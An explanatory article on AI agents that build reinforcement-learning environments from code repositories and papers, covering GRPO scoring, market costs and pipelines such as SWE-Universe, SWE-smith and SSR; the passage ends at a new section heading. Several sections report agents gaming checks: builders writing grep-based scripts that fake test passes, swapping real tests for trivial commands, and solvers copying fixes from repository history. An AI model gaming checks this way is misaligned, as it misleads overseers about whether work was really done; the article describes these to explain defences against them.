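# AI agents that build their own reinforcement-learning environments from web data

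## What a training environment is and what it means for an AI to build one

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, go through this after first learning to predict human text. The first stage needs only text, which is plentiful on the web, but reinforcement learning needs tasks, each with a setting to work in and a reliable way to score the result. People have built most of these by hand. In 2025 and 2026, researchers began using AI agents to build them. These agents are language models that can run commands, edit files and respond to the results, and they work from material people have already put on the web, such as code repositories,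 scientific papers, manuals and whole websites.

### One task, eight attempts

Suppose a small Python library counts the days between two dates and gets leap years wrong. The task gives the model a copy of the library and a request to fix the fault. The model makes eight attempts, called rollouts. In each one, it reads files, edits code, runs it, and stops when it has finished or given up. The rollouts differ because the model's output is partly random. A script then runs a set of tests on each result and awards 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. In this example, two of the eight pass.

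The training algorithm has to turn those eight scores into an update. A common choice is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each rollout with the others on the same task. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, give its central quantity, the group-normalised advantage of rollout i, as

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

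where rᵢ is the rollout's score, μ the mean score of the group and σ its standard deviation. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to σ, which prevents division by zero.) With two passes in eight, μ is 0.25 and σ is 0.43, so each passing rollout has an advantage of +1.73 and each failing one −0.58. The algorithm raises the probability of the words in the passing rollouts and lowers the probability of those in the failing ones, in proportion to the advantage. Two further terms in the formula limit how far the model can move. Every word in a rollout carries the same advantage, so if a passing rollout included a pointless detour, the update reinforces the detour as well.

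| Passes out of eight | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none occurred | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.33 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none occurred |

The top and bottom rows matter most to anyone who builds tasks. If all eight rollouts fail or all eight pass, each score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. The lab has still paid for the rollouts, but their scores contribute nothing to the update.

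A task's difficulty therefore depends on the model attempting it. Barber and Denain questioned 18 people in the industry for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. Several said a task should have a pass rate of at least 2 to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. Such large groups make sense because, at a 2% pass rate, a group of eight rollouts contains no success about 85% of the time, compared with only about 27% for a group of 64. One person said a task might be ready to discard at a pass rate of around 70%.

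The formula also gives a single pass among 64 rollouts an advantage of about +7.9, far more than any pass in the table. If the marking script passed that rollout by mistake, training reinforces the error and gives it more weight than any other rollout in the group.

### The parts of an environment

The environment is the setting in which the model works. It has a starting state, actions the model may take, observations the model receives in reply, and a score. Li and colleagues define it as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard object in reinforcement learning. This consists of states, actions, a rule for how each action changes the state, a reward function, observations, a rule for which observation the agent receives, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. In the date example, the state is everything on the computer's disk and in its memory,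 the actions are the commands and edits the model writes, the observations are what the terminal prints, and the reward comes from the test script. "Partially observable" means that the model sees only what its commands return and must infer the rest of the state.

A task is one assignment inside an environment, with its own instructions and scoring method, though some people use "environment" for both. Barber and Denain note that a simulated spreadsheet program might support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment more often holds one, because setting up a repository takes relatively little work. The grader, which most papers call a verifier, is the program or model that scores an attempt. It may be a set of software tests or a second language model with a marking scheme. The solver is the model that attempts the tasks and learns from the scores, and the builder is the AI agent that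 constructs the environments. The same model can be both solver and builder.

A valid environment runs, has a task the solver can complete as stated, and has a grader that passes correct solutions and fails wrong ones. The date library environment could fail to meet each of these conditions. A missing software package would stop it from running. If the tests require a negative number when the dates come in reverse order, but the instructions leave this out, a solver can succeed only by guessing. If the tests cover only the year 2024, a solver can hard-code that year's leap day and pass, which is a false acceptance. If they require the exact wording of an error message, a correct fix with different wording fails, which is a false rejection. Training continues despite these faults because the broken environment still produces scores and the algorithm still uses them.

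Xataka's *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which develops Claude, was producing new environments faster than its tools and staff could check them. In April 2026 it froze changes to its production environments for about a month. More than 10% of the environments turned out to have some problem, and human reviewers had dismissed some real warnings as false alarms.

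### Who builds environments now, and what they cost

Barber and Denain describe four kinds of human-run supplier. Specialised startups build environments for particular fields. Older data companies such as Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing have expanded from human-labelled data into environments, and can staff a project quickly. AI labs have in-house teams, which lets them keep their training priorities confidential and avoid paying a vendor's margin. Software companies also partner with labs, and probably often help to build environments around their own products.

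Barber and Denain mostly heard prices between $200 and $2,000 for a single task, with $20,000 possible but rare. Contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter. Customers pay four to five times as much for exclusive rights. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that a copy of a website typically costs $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned around $300,000 for a high-quality replica of a product as complex as Slack.

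Whether that is expensive depends on how much the computing for each task costs. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* gives an example in which a training run uses 64 rollouts of 500,000 tokens (word fragments) each. At $15 per million tokens, each run costs $480, and five runs over a task's lifetime cost $2,400. On that arithmetic, a lab that saves money on a sloppy task wastes more on computing. Mechanize sells environments, so it has a financial interest in this conclusion. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) gives a much rougher estimate of $10 to $1,000 for the computing cost of training on a hard software task, and still concludes that heavy spending per environment could be justified.

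The market has since grown considerably. A product manager at Scale AI, a large data company, told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, that more than half of its training work involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. Snorkel AI, which sells datasets and environments, reached an annualised revenue of over $350 million in September 2026, up from roughly $20 million a year before, according to Reuters' *Snorkel AI valued at $3.5 billion*. Halluminate, a firm with nine employees, builds environments for financial work. Its chief executive told Shao (2026), in *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*, that its customers include four of the top five closed-source American labs and that its annualised revenue is in the mid-eight figures. He also said that its environments have to roughly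 double in complexity every six to eight months to stay useful. That is one seller's estimate, but it is what one would expect from the GRPO arithmetic, because as solvers improve, more groups of rollouts consist entirely of passes.

American vendors also sell environments to Chinese labs. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* estimates their data sales to these labs at roughly half a billion dollars, including environments. Once a vendor has built an environment, selling it again costs almost nothing, and its value falls as models improve, so the vendor has a strong incentive to sell it quickly and to many buyers. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports that sellers in China quote 1,000 to 3,000 yuan for a single record of a user's behaviour and about 10,000 yuan for a work session with the full sequence of operations.

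Besides money, labs are constrained by quality and by the number of tasks they need. "Maintaining quality while scaling is the number one bottleneck," one founder told Barber and Denain, and a researcher wondered how to make sure that contractors weren't using language models themselves. In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) estimated that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems, which would take a person some six years of continuous work at five minutes each. They estimated that for labs to spend as much computing on reinforcement learning as they then spent on learning from text, they would need tasks that would take a person about 10,000 years. If the average task took eight hours, that would mean around 11 million tasks, which would cost $2 billion to $22 billion at $200 to $2,000 each. Barnett, Besiroglu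 and Erdil work at Mechanize, and their figure is an order-of-magnitude estimate at best, but it shows why researchers look for a way to make tasks that doesn't require a person to write each one from scratch.

### Finished human work as the answer key

The proposals all make tasks from finished human work. The builder hides or damages part of a piece of work, asks the solver to restore or find that part, and keeps the original as the answer key. The builder needs to know which part to hide or damage, but it does not need to be able to do the work itself.

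A code repository is a good source for an environment because it stores past versions of the code. The builder restores the version from just before a programmer fixed a bug, gives it to the solver with a description of the problem, and grades the result with the tests that accompanied the fix. The programmer's fix is the reference solution, an answer known or assumed to be right, and running the tests on it shows that a passing answer exists.

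To build an environment from a published scientific paper, the builder copies the paper and introduces an error that matters, for instance by reversing an inequality in a proof or changing a sample size so that the reported statistics no longer match. The solver has to find the error, and the builder's record of the change is the answer key. Several datasets of such planted errors already exist.

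In June 2025, Barnett and colleagues proposed a broader version for software, called "replication training". The solver receives a detailed specification of an existing program and must write one that behaves identically, with the original as the reference. They compared this to the earlier stage of training, for which labs collect text that already exists on the web instead of having it written. They conceded that good tests are still hard to write and that programmers rarely copy a program exactly.

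The designer of an environment sets its difficulty by choosing how much of the original work to hide. *From Reproduction to Replication* (Kim, Wilf and colleagues, 2025) gives an agent a research paper and its code with varying amounts removed, so the task ranges from running existing experiments to rewriting them from nothing. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) takes five prominent machine-learning papers and keeps the datasets, the evaluation code and the older methods used for comparison, but withholds the method each paper introduced. The agent has to invent something that beats strong human baselines on the paper's own measure. The original result serves as a score to beat more than an answer key, so the agent can find a solution the original researchers never thought of. Both projects built tests of ability, but the same approach can be used to build training environments.

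The same method also works on text that a computer cannot run. *Golden Goose* hides an important step in an explanation, taken from a source such as a science textbook or a cybersecurity web page, and asks the model to pick the missing step from several plausible options. The paper presents this as a remedy for a shortage of checkable problems, since models often stop improving once they have seen the available ones many times. Commercial vendors apply the same principle to private material. ChinaTalk reports that they spend huge sums on companies' code repositories to get the bugs and the engineers' fixes.

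All of this depends on some tasks being easier to check than to do. *Scaling Environments for LLM Agents in the Era of Learning from Interaction* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) contrasts fields such as mathematics and programming, where good solutions are hard to produce but easy to check, with fields such as creative writing and policy-making, where checking takes expert judgment or a long wait. In the easy-to-check fields, developers can use a simple grader to train a much stronger solver. Hiding or damaging finished work extends that advantage to material that came with no grader, because the original work supplies the answer.

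The original is still an imperfect answer key. A bug may have many good fixes, and the repository records only one. A paper may contain real errors besides the planted one, and a solver that reports them deserves credit but gets none under the key. The answer is also often public. One researcher told Barber and Denain that a model might search for the solution online, or find it in later versions of the code if the builder left them in the repository. Planting an error only partly solves this problem, because a solver that remembers the original paper can spot the altered line without following the argument.

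### Three degrees of autonomy

"AI-built environment" can describe quite different divisions of labour between people and AI. In the least autonomous version, people write a fixed pipeline that calls a language model at certain steps. *Golden Goose* follows the same steps for every page, and the model only chooses the passage to hide and writes the wrong options. Such a pipeline is cheap and people can inspect its steps, but when a page doesn't fit, it can only discard the result.

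A building agent has more freedom: it receives a source and a goal, chooses its own steps, runs what it has made, reads the error messages and fixes the faults. VeriEnv, from *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026), uses a coding agent to clone a website into a working copy with its pages, internal logic and database. Because the system has access to the copy's internals, it can generate each task together with a program that checks the outcome. SWE-Universe does similar work with code repositories. People still decide what kind of environment to make and why, but the agent now judges when it is finished, and it is much easier to make an environment that runs than one that is valid.

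The most autonomous builders also choose what to train on, and training changes the builders themselves. In *From Trainee to Trainer*, the model under training analyses its failed attempts, diagnoses its weaknesses and proposes the next environment. Engineers usually do this by guesswork between training stages. In R-Zero, a related design by Huang and colleagues, a challenger uses the solver's uncertainty to propose tasks near the limit of what the solver can do, and the solver then trains on a filtered set of them. SPADE also trains the builder. Someone has to specify what counts as a good task in such designs, and a builder that learns from its own scores can exploit a poor specification just as a solver can exploit a poor grader.

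Commercial practice is more conservative, at least where companies describe it. Reuters reports that human experts at Snorkel devise the scenarios, tasks and marking schemes, while AI automates much of the checking. Snorkel's chief executive, Alex Ratner, expects all data useful to labs to involve some human input for the foreseeable future. He has a stake in that prediction because his company depends on tens of thousands of human specialists. But Redwood Research, which has no such stake, also judged in September 2025 that AIs would struggle to build high-quality environments mostly on their own.

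## Rebuilding software repositories and replaying their histories

AI agents have already built hundreds of thousands of training environments from software repositories, and most of these start from a pull request. A pull request is a proposed change to a repository, which the maintainers review and may merge. It often addresses an issue, which is a written report of a bug or a missing feature, and it often includes tests. In 2024 Carlos Jimenez and colleagues published SWE-bench, a benchmark that uses each such pull request as a task, with the issue as the problem statement. Getting each old version of the code to run took a lot of manual work, which researchers have since delegated to agents.

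### From pull request to environment

In the date library example, a user files an issue about leap years, and a programmer answers with a pull request that corrects a function in one file and adds a leap-year test in another. The builder first splits this change into a test patch, which holds the new test, and a fix patch, which holds the correction. If some of the correction ends up in the test patch, the solver starts with part of the answer already in place.

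*MindForge* (Chen, Chawa and colleagues, 2026) describes how to split each pull request into a test patch and a fix patch. A small program sorts the changed files by name. If a name is ambiguous, the program parses the code to check whether every added line is inside a test. A language model reviews the result. The evaluation script must then fail with only the test patch applied and pass once the fix patch is added. An agent intervenes only if one of these checks goes wrong. About 90% of the pull requests that reached this stage split cleanly. Most of the rest had tests in the same file as the code they test, which is common in Rust.

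Getting the old version to run is usually harder. The builder works in a container, an isolated package of an operating system, the repository and the software it depends on, which anyone can copy and start. Code from several years ago may break with today's versions of that software. In *Scaling RL Environments for SWE Agents*, an early experiment with Claude 3.7, Zhang addressed this with a tool that looks up the newest version of each package available on the date of the pull request. On 300 pull requests from SWE-bench's 12 repositories, the method succeeded 85.77% of the time at about $0.40 a run. It worked every time for two of the repositories and about 60% of the time for two others, and it did worse on older pull requests. Zhang measured only installation, because people had already written the test commands and the programs that read the test output.

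*EnvAgent* (Cheng, Low and colleagues, 2026) explains why installation is hard to automate. A project's requirements are spread across its README, package lists, build scripts and source code, which may contradict one another. Installing a package to fix one error can cause another. A container can also start normally but be set up incorrectly, for instance when a missing optional package makes the test program silently skip some tests.

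Once the library runs, the builder writes an evaluation script. The script usually runs the tests from the test patch, but the builder may write new ones if there is no simple way to run the originals. Only the script's exit code, the number a program returns when it stops, counts as the result. Zero means the tests passed, and any other number means they failed. Exit codes work the same way in every programming language, so one pipeline can handle Python, Go and Rust without code to interpret each language's test reports.

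The pipeline then runs the script on the broken code and again on the fixed code. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MEnvAgent*, write the condition for accepting the environment as

ε(R, S, T) = 1 and ε(R′, S, T) = 0

where R is the repository before the fix, R′ the repository after it, S the installed environment, T the test configuration, and ε is 0 if the tests pass and 1 if they fail. Tests that meet this condition are fail-to-pass tests. Their agent got the tests to pass on the fixed code in 49.0% of benchmark tasks but met the full condition in only 38.4%. In the other 10.6% the tests passed on the broken code too, and a solver could have earned full marks there by doing nothing.

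Many pipelines also keep pass-to-pass tests, which pass both before and after the fix. These catch a solver whose fix for leap years breaks ordinary years. *GLM-5* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese lab Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes a pipeline in which a language model writes a program that extracts both kinds of test from each project's test output.

If the script gives the wrong result on either version, the builder reads the output, changes the installation or the script, and tries again until it succeeds or reaches a limit. MindForge runs its final check in a fresh container that the builder cannot access, and rebuilds everything from the builder's written recipe, because after an hour of trial and error the old container may work only because of a leftover file that nobody recorded. *BootstrapAgent* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does the same for general repository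 setup, making quick repairs in a used container before a final run in a clean one. It also compares each revision with the original plan, since a builder that keeps failing may replace a real test with something trivial, such as a command that prints the software's version.

### SWE-Universe

*SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, February 2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team and Zhejiang University, describes the largest published run of this process. The researchers collected about 33.3 million pull requests from 2021 to 2025. They dropped those that changed too many files or lines or had no recognisable tests, and favoured those with a linked issue, which left about 1 million candidates. Their building agent succeeded on 75.9% of these and produced 717,122 environments. Another 90,571 came from 2025 pull requests without an issue, whose titles and descriptions served as the problem statement.

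The 807,693 environments cover 52,960 repositories and represent about one in forty of the initial pull requests. A quarter of the environments are in Python, and a little over a fifth are in JavaScript or TypeScript. Less than 5% are in C or C++, and these have the longest evaluation scripts, averaging 46 lines compared with 19 for Rust.

The agent has a command line and two tools, one that applies the fix patch and one that removes it, so it can try its script on the code with and without the fix as it works. On a held-out set of pull requests, this kind of repeated self-checking raised build success from 82.6% to 94%. The 75.9% from the full run is the better guide to the method's yield at scale.

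Self-checking can accept a script that meets the fail-to-pass condition without running any of the project's code. In one of the paper's examples, the agent had to write a script for a Scala bug fix and used grep, a standard text-search tool, to look for code structures that the fix had introduced. The search finds nothing in the broken version and succeeds in the fixed one, so the script returns the expected exit codes. It would be useless as a grader, because a solver could pass by pasting the expected text into a function that still gives wrong answers, and a correct fix with different wording would fail.

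The pipeline therefore has a language model read every script and reject those that search the source text instead of running it. This check happens inside the agent's working loop, so after a rejection the agent can try again and the pull request isn't discarded. Chen, Zhang and colleagues accept scripts that run the project's own tests or tests the agent wrote, as long as the code under test runs.

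They also measured how often different models resort to such scripts. Their benchmark has 320 pull requests, split evenly among seven language groups and an "others" category.

| Builder model | Success, rejecting "hacked" scripts | Success, counting them | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Next-80A3 | 78.44% | 82.50% | 4.06 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77.81% | 85.00% | 7.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 75.62% | 85.62% | 10.00 |
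| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.69% | 72.50% | 2.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.88% | 71.56% | 4.68 |
| GLM-4.7 | 58.44% | 64.06% | 5.62 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 54.69% | 61.88% | 7.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54.06% | 59.38% | 5.32 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 48.75% | 55.62% | 6.87 |

Qwen-Next-80A3 is the team's own builder, a fairly small model that they trained on successful building attempts after removing the hacked ones. Its lead over Claude Opus 4.5 is two pull requests out of 320, too small to call it the better builder. Its main advantage is that it is cheap enough to run a million times. Counting only exit codes would have put Claude Sonnet 4 first. Gemini 3 Pro had a smaller gap without the custom training, although the paper credits that training with the smallest gap among the top performers.

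Success rates varied widely by programming language. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 95% of the Python pull requests and 52.5% of those in C and C++, where DeepSeek-V3.2 succeeded on 15%. Both models were current at the start of 2026, and stronger ones have appeared since.

An environment can pass all these checks and still be a bad task. Chen, Zhang and colleagues found ambiguous or incomplete descriptions, containers that didn't match the stated requirements, and tests that didn't match the description. They built another agent to judge quality, and it agreed with human labels 78.72% of the time. Their dataset is 38 times larger than SWE-rebench, an earlier automatically built collection, and the agent rated the two about equal in quality. A judge that errs on about one item in five can give a rough comparison of two datasets, but it is too unreliable to filter individual tasks. A later section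 gives the arithmetic.

Training on the environments helped. Reinforcement learning raised a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model from about 32% to 42.0% on SWE-bench Multilingual, a test of bug fixing in several languages. Another model, trained on 500,000 successful rollouts, rose from about 31% to over 46% on the same test. Alibaba's flagship of the time, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, reached 75.3% on a mainly Python test after the team applied the method to it. So the good environments helped more than the bad ones hurt, at least at this level of skill. The results don't show how much better a smaller, cleaner set would have done.

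### Later builders, and what they count as success

Guo and colleagues tested MEnvAgent on 1,000 tasks from 200 repositories in ten languages. The system divides the work among several agents, which plan the installation, carry it out and diagnose failures. It scored 38.4%, compared with 29.8% for SWE-Factory, the strongest earlier system they tested, and took 43% less time. It saves much of that time by looking for an environment it has already built for the same repository, preferably the same version, and adjusting it with a few commands. In a Python experiment with ten tasks per repository, this reuse raised the share of tasks whose tests passed on the fixed code from 40.5% to 59.0%. Larger repositories failed more often, and C and C++ projects tended to fail during compilation or run out of time.

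MindForge, from May 2026, started with about 3,900 pull requests in four languages. It built just over 1,900 working environments, of which about 1,700 also had a clean split between fix and tests. From a preliminary manual review, Chen, Chawa and colleagues concluded that the failures were pull requests that added features rather than fixed bugs. A script can often test a bug fix by calling the affected code and checking that it no longer crashes, but to test a new feature it has to establish that the feature does what it should. If they are right, a collection built this way will contain a higher proportion of bug fixes to new features than programmers' actual work does.

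The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) says build success rose from 16.5% to 57.2%, mostly because of better support for installing dependencies and starting tests. The pipeline produced more than 100,000 environments in 12 languages. The report also warns that relying on exit codes and surface-level logs can lead a pipeline to accept environments that never run the intended tests. GLM-5's pipeline produced over 10,000 environments from thousands of repositories in nine languages. In a companion pipeline that starts from web pages about code, an agent writes a command-line task from each page and revises it until it passes an automatic validation script.

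EnvAgent, from November 2026, covers only the installation step. Cheng and colleagues gave it 54 repositories and checked the resulting containers against 2,108 hand-written requirements. Averaged over four models, EnvAgent produced 43.5 containers that built and ran, compared with 23.5 for the standard coding agents Codex and Claude Code using the same models. The models were old and mostly inexpensive, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 3.5, chosen so that a strong model would not hide the effect of the surrounding system. EnvAgent's advantage comes partly from working longer. With Claude Opus 4, it spent an average of 43 minutes and $10.50 per repository, while Claude Code stopped after 84 seconds and $0.58.

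The success rates of these systems look comparable, but they measure different things.

| System | Tried on | What counts as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BootstrapAgent | 212 repositories | Setup and a minimal check pass in a fresh container | 92.9% |
| Zhang's experiment | 300 pull requests | Target tests pass after the fix, with human-written test commands | 85.77% |
| EnvAgent | 54 repositories | The container builds and runs | 81% |
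| SWE-Universe | About 1 million filtered pull requests | Script fails before the fix, passes after it, and runs the code | 75.9% |
| MindForge | About 3,900 pull requests | The same, plus a rebuild from the recipe and a clean patch split | About 44% |
| MEnvAgent | 1,000 tasks in ten languages | Tests fail before the fix and pass after it | 38.4% |

The highest rates occur under the loosest criteria, except in SWE-Universe, which had a specially trained builder and a large pool of pull requests to choose from. None of these criteria requires that the solver be able to tell from the description what the tests check.

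### Planting bugs in working code

Replaying a repository's history means installing the software again for many different dates. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) instead installs one recent version of a repository and breaks it in hundreds of ways. An agent installs the software and a person checks the installation, which takes about eight minutes per repository. The pipeline then runs the repository's existing tests on each candidate bug and keeps the bugs that make at least one previously passing test fail. A language model writes an issue from the change, one of the failing tests and the test output. The original code is the reference solution.

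This produced 50,137 tasks from 128 Python repositories for $1,360 and about 20 hours of one researcher's time. All tasks from a repository share one container, so the collection takes up 295 gigabytes. Yang, Lieret and colleagues estimate that giving each task its own container would have required 50 to 150 terabytes.

They made the bugs in five ways. To compare four of them, they trained a small model on the same number of successful rollouts from each and measured how many real issues it could then solve.

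| How the bug arises | Candidates that break a test | Median lines changed | Trained model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model inserts a bug on request | 56.0% | 3 | 5.7% |
| A model rewrites a function from its description | 35.0% | 24 | 8.8% |
| A program makes random edits, such as deleting a loop | 40.2% | 5 | 8.6% |
| A model undoes an old pull request | 33.8% | 14 | 9.2% |
| A program combines several existing bugs | 96.9% | 11 | not compared |

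Of the four methods, asking directly for a bug had the highest yield but gave the worst training data, so a builder that chose by yield alone would have picked the wrong one. The other three methods' scores were within the margin of error, so bugs introduced by accident during a rewrite worked about as well as bugs from the repository's real history.

Version control records changes to code but not to the machine the code runs on, so it can't be used to replay how a server broke. *CLI-Gym* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses an agent to create the failures instead. The agent starts in a container where all the tests pass and must make chosen tests fail by changing the system. In one example, it zeroed part of the header in two shared libraries that the data-analysis package pandas depends on. Pandas and some basic Linux commands then failed to load. The project's own code was intact, so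 a solver has to trace the errors to the damaged files.

The method produced 1,655 tasks from 29 repositories without human work, using 2.3 billion tokens. Strong models produced 417 successful repairs, but Lin and colleagues discarded 126 because the model had used a shortcut or the problem was trivial. They trained a large Qwen model on the remaining 291, and its score on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, rose by 21.1 points to 46.1%, a big gain from so few examples. However, the faults were deliberately introduced, and machines in ordinary use more often break because of a bad update or a wrong setting than because of zeroed file headers.

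### One model as saboteur and repairer

In SWE-smith and CLI-Gym, the supply of bugs doesn't change as the solver improves. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, use one 32-billion-parameter model to plant bugs and repair them, and train it on the results of both. Their method, SSR, starts from a container with a repository and its dependencies already installed, so it doesn't address the installation problem that takes up most of the effort in the other projects. It receives no issues, test commands or information about the programming language.

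As bug-planter, the model works out how to run the tests and then produces five files: a script that runs the tests, a list of the test files, a program that reads the results, a patch that introduces the bug, and a patch that removes or weakens tests to hide the bug. The solver receives the repository with both patches applied, along with the reverse of the second patch, which shows the tests it has to satisfy, but no description in ordinary language.

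Automatic checks reject invalid bugs before the solver sees them. The tests must pass on the original code, enough of them must fail once the bug is in, and weakening the tests must hide some of the failures. Another check restores the changed files one at a time and requires each restoration to make at least one failing test pass again, which stops the model from padding a simple bug with irrelevant changes.

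The reward for planting a bug depends on the solve rate s, the share of repair attempts that succeed:

- −1 if the bug fails the checks
- −α if s is 0 or 1
- 1 − (1 + α)s for any value in between

Wei and colleagues set α to 0.8. A bug that is fixed in one of eight attempts gets a reward of 0.775, compared with 0.1 for a bug fixed in half the attempts and −0.575 for one fixed in seven of eight. The formula therefore favours bugs that are very hard but possible to fix. Under GRPO, a rare success on such a bug also gets a large advantage.

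Over training, the model gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. It stayed ahead of a version trained in the same containers on human-written issues and tests, even though both benchmarks describe bugs in ordinary language, which SSR never trained on. The solve-rate formula contributed little to these gains. Results were nearly as good when Wei and colleagues replaced it with a plain reward for passing the checks. They suspect that a single noisy number gives the model too little information about how to make a better bug.

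The instructions for planting bugs mattered more. Simply asking the model for a bug led to trivial one-line changes, such as turning a 0 into a 1. Telling it to remove large pieces of code worked better, and combining that with reverting old changes from the repository's history worked best. SSR also reuses the solver's failed repairs as new bugs, which look more like programmers' mistakes than a missing block of code does. Training only on repairs, with bugs saved from an earlier run, did worse than the full loop.

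*SWE-growth* (2026) adds a third role, a teacher model with fixed weights that attempts each planted bug with the same budget as the student. If the teacher fixes a bug that the student fails to fix, the bug is solvable. In SSR, a solve rate of zero can mean either that the bug is slightly too hard for the solver or that the task is impossible, and the reward is the same in both cases.

### Matching an existing program

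In replication training, the solver writes its own copy of an existing program, so the task doesn't require a bug or a repository history. Barnett and colleagues suggested starting with small command-line tools, such as those for obscure hashing and encryption algorithms, and moving on to websites, professional software and games.

*ProgramGym* (Yang, Bao and colleagues, October 2026) implements a version of this. The solver gets a program it can run but not read, plus the user documentation, in a container without network access. It has to work out what the program does by trying inputs and watching the outputs, and write its own source code in any compiled language. The grader feeds the same inputs to both programs and compares their behaviour. Yang, Bao and colleagues built 1,648 such environments in C, C++, Go and Rust from a pool of 30,459 candidate repositories.

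Most of the builder's effort goes into the tests. An agent writes tests for each part of the program, and the pipeline flags those that the original program fails, those whose results change when repeated, those that a dummy program can pass, and those whose conditions are too weak. The agent then repairs the flagged tests and writes more for code that no test has reached. The finished environments have an average of 404 tests each, which exercise a mean of 73% of the original program's functionality. Building the environments took about 137 billion tokens, or 83 million per environment.

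Even so, passing a finite set of tests shows only that two programs agree on the inputs tested. Complete replicas also remain rare. After training on successful rollouts from these environments, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model passed 42.84% of the tests on a separate benchmark, up from 34.87%. But the share of programs on which it passed at least 95% of the tests fell from 3.5% to 1.5%. The model reproduced more of each program's behavior on average, but still fell well short of the exact match that Barnett and colleagues had in mind.

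Replication also changes what counts as correct. The grader doesn't check how the solver organises its code, so it accepts designs that a repository's own tests might reject. But the original program is the standard even where it has bugs, so a solver that handles some input more sensibly than the original loses marks.

### When the solver can find the answer

Git, the system that most repositories use to record changes, normally keeps the complete history in every copy. If a builder sets the code back to the version before the fix but leaves the later versions in the folder, one command can display the fix. A 2025 report on SWE-bench's issue tracker described this loophole. Guo and colleagues closed it before testing their models, so they warn that their scores may be slightly lower than official ones.

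Leaving a fix in the repository's history does more harm in training than inflating the score. A rollout that copies the fix earns full reward, so the model learns to look for answers instead of bugs.

As a defence, MindForge deletes all references to later versions before the builder sees the repository. SSR lets the bug-planter use the history for ideas, then replaces the whole history with a single entry. SSR also restores the original test files before grading, so a solver gains nothing by editing them.

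Removing the history doesn't help if the solver can reach the internet. The corrected code is in the public repository and the project's latest release, so a routine package update could install the answer. ProgramGym prevents this by cutting off the network. Without a network, though, the builder must put everything the solver might legitimately need into the container beforehand, and the solver gets no practice in looking things up online.

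None of this removes the fixes a model has already memorised. Language models learn from text that includes popular repositories, often with the fix. Planted bugs have the same problem, because in SWE-smith and SSR the right answer is usually the original code, which is public. A builder can use pull requests from after the model's training data ends, but there are few of these, and each new model's later cutoff rules some of them out. Many projects exclude repositories or pull requests that appear in well-known benchmarks. This helps prevent inflated benchmark scores, but it doesn't address memorised answers to the training tasks.

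### What the old tests cannot judge

Tests taken from history are prone to reject correct fixes, because the programmer who wrote them already knew what the original fix looked like. A test may call a new function by the name the programmer chose, even though that name doesn't appear in the issue. The fail-to-pass check can't detect this, because it tries only the original fix.

Builders have begun to deal with underspecified prompts by changing the instructions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that an underspecified prompt can make it hard for an agent to solve a task in the way the grader expects. Its pipeline, which draws on SWE-Universe, adds a separate quality-filtering stage. GLM-5's pipeline adds requirements to the task description so that the agent's work fits the tests. These added requirements make the grading fairer, but they also leave the agent fewer design decisions.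 A task that specifies the function's name, inputs and error messages no longer tests whether the agent can choose them well.

Tests also don't measure how readable the code is. One solver may fix the leap-year bug with a clear three-line change, and another may copy the whole function and add a special case for every leap year in the tests. If both pass, both get a reward of 1, even though a maintainer would merge the first change and send back the second. Code that is slow, insecure or hard to extend also goes unpenalized unless a test checks for those problems.

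The source material is also skewed. SWE-Universe discarded every pull request without recognisable tests, so its tasks come from projects and kinds of work where people write tests. The fail-to-pass condition narrows the selection further. If programmers restructure code to make it easier to read and leave its behaviour unchanged, every test gives the same result before and after, so the pipeline rejects the pull request.

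## Planting errors in scientific papers and replicating their results

When a builder plants a bug in code, the project's tests can grade the solver, because some of them fail until the bug is removed. Scientific papers have no such tests, so when a builder alters an argument in a paper, the only record of the error is the builder's note of what it changed. The grader compares the solver's report with that note. If the change is actually harmless, the grader will penalize every solver that reads the paper correctly.

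### From a central claim to a hidden error

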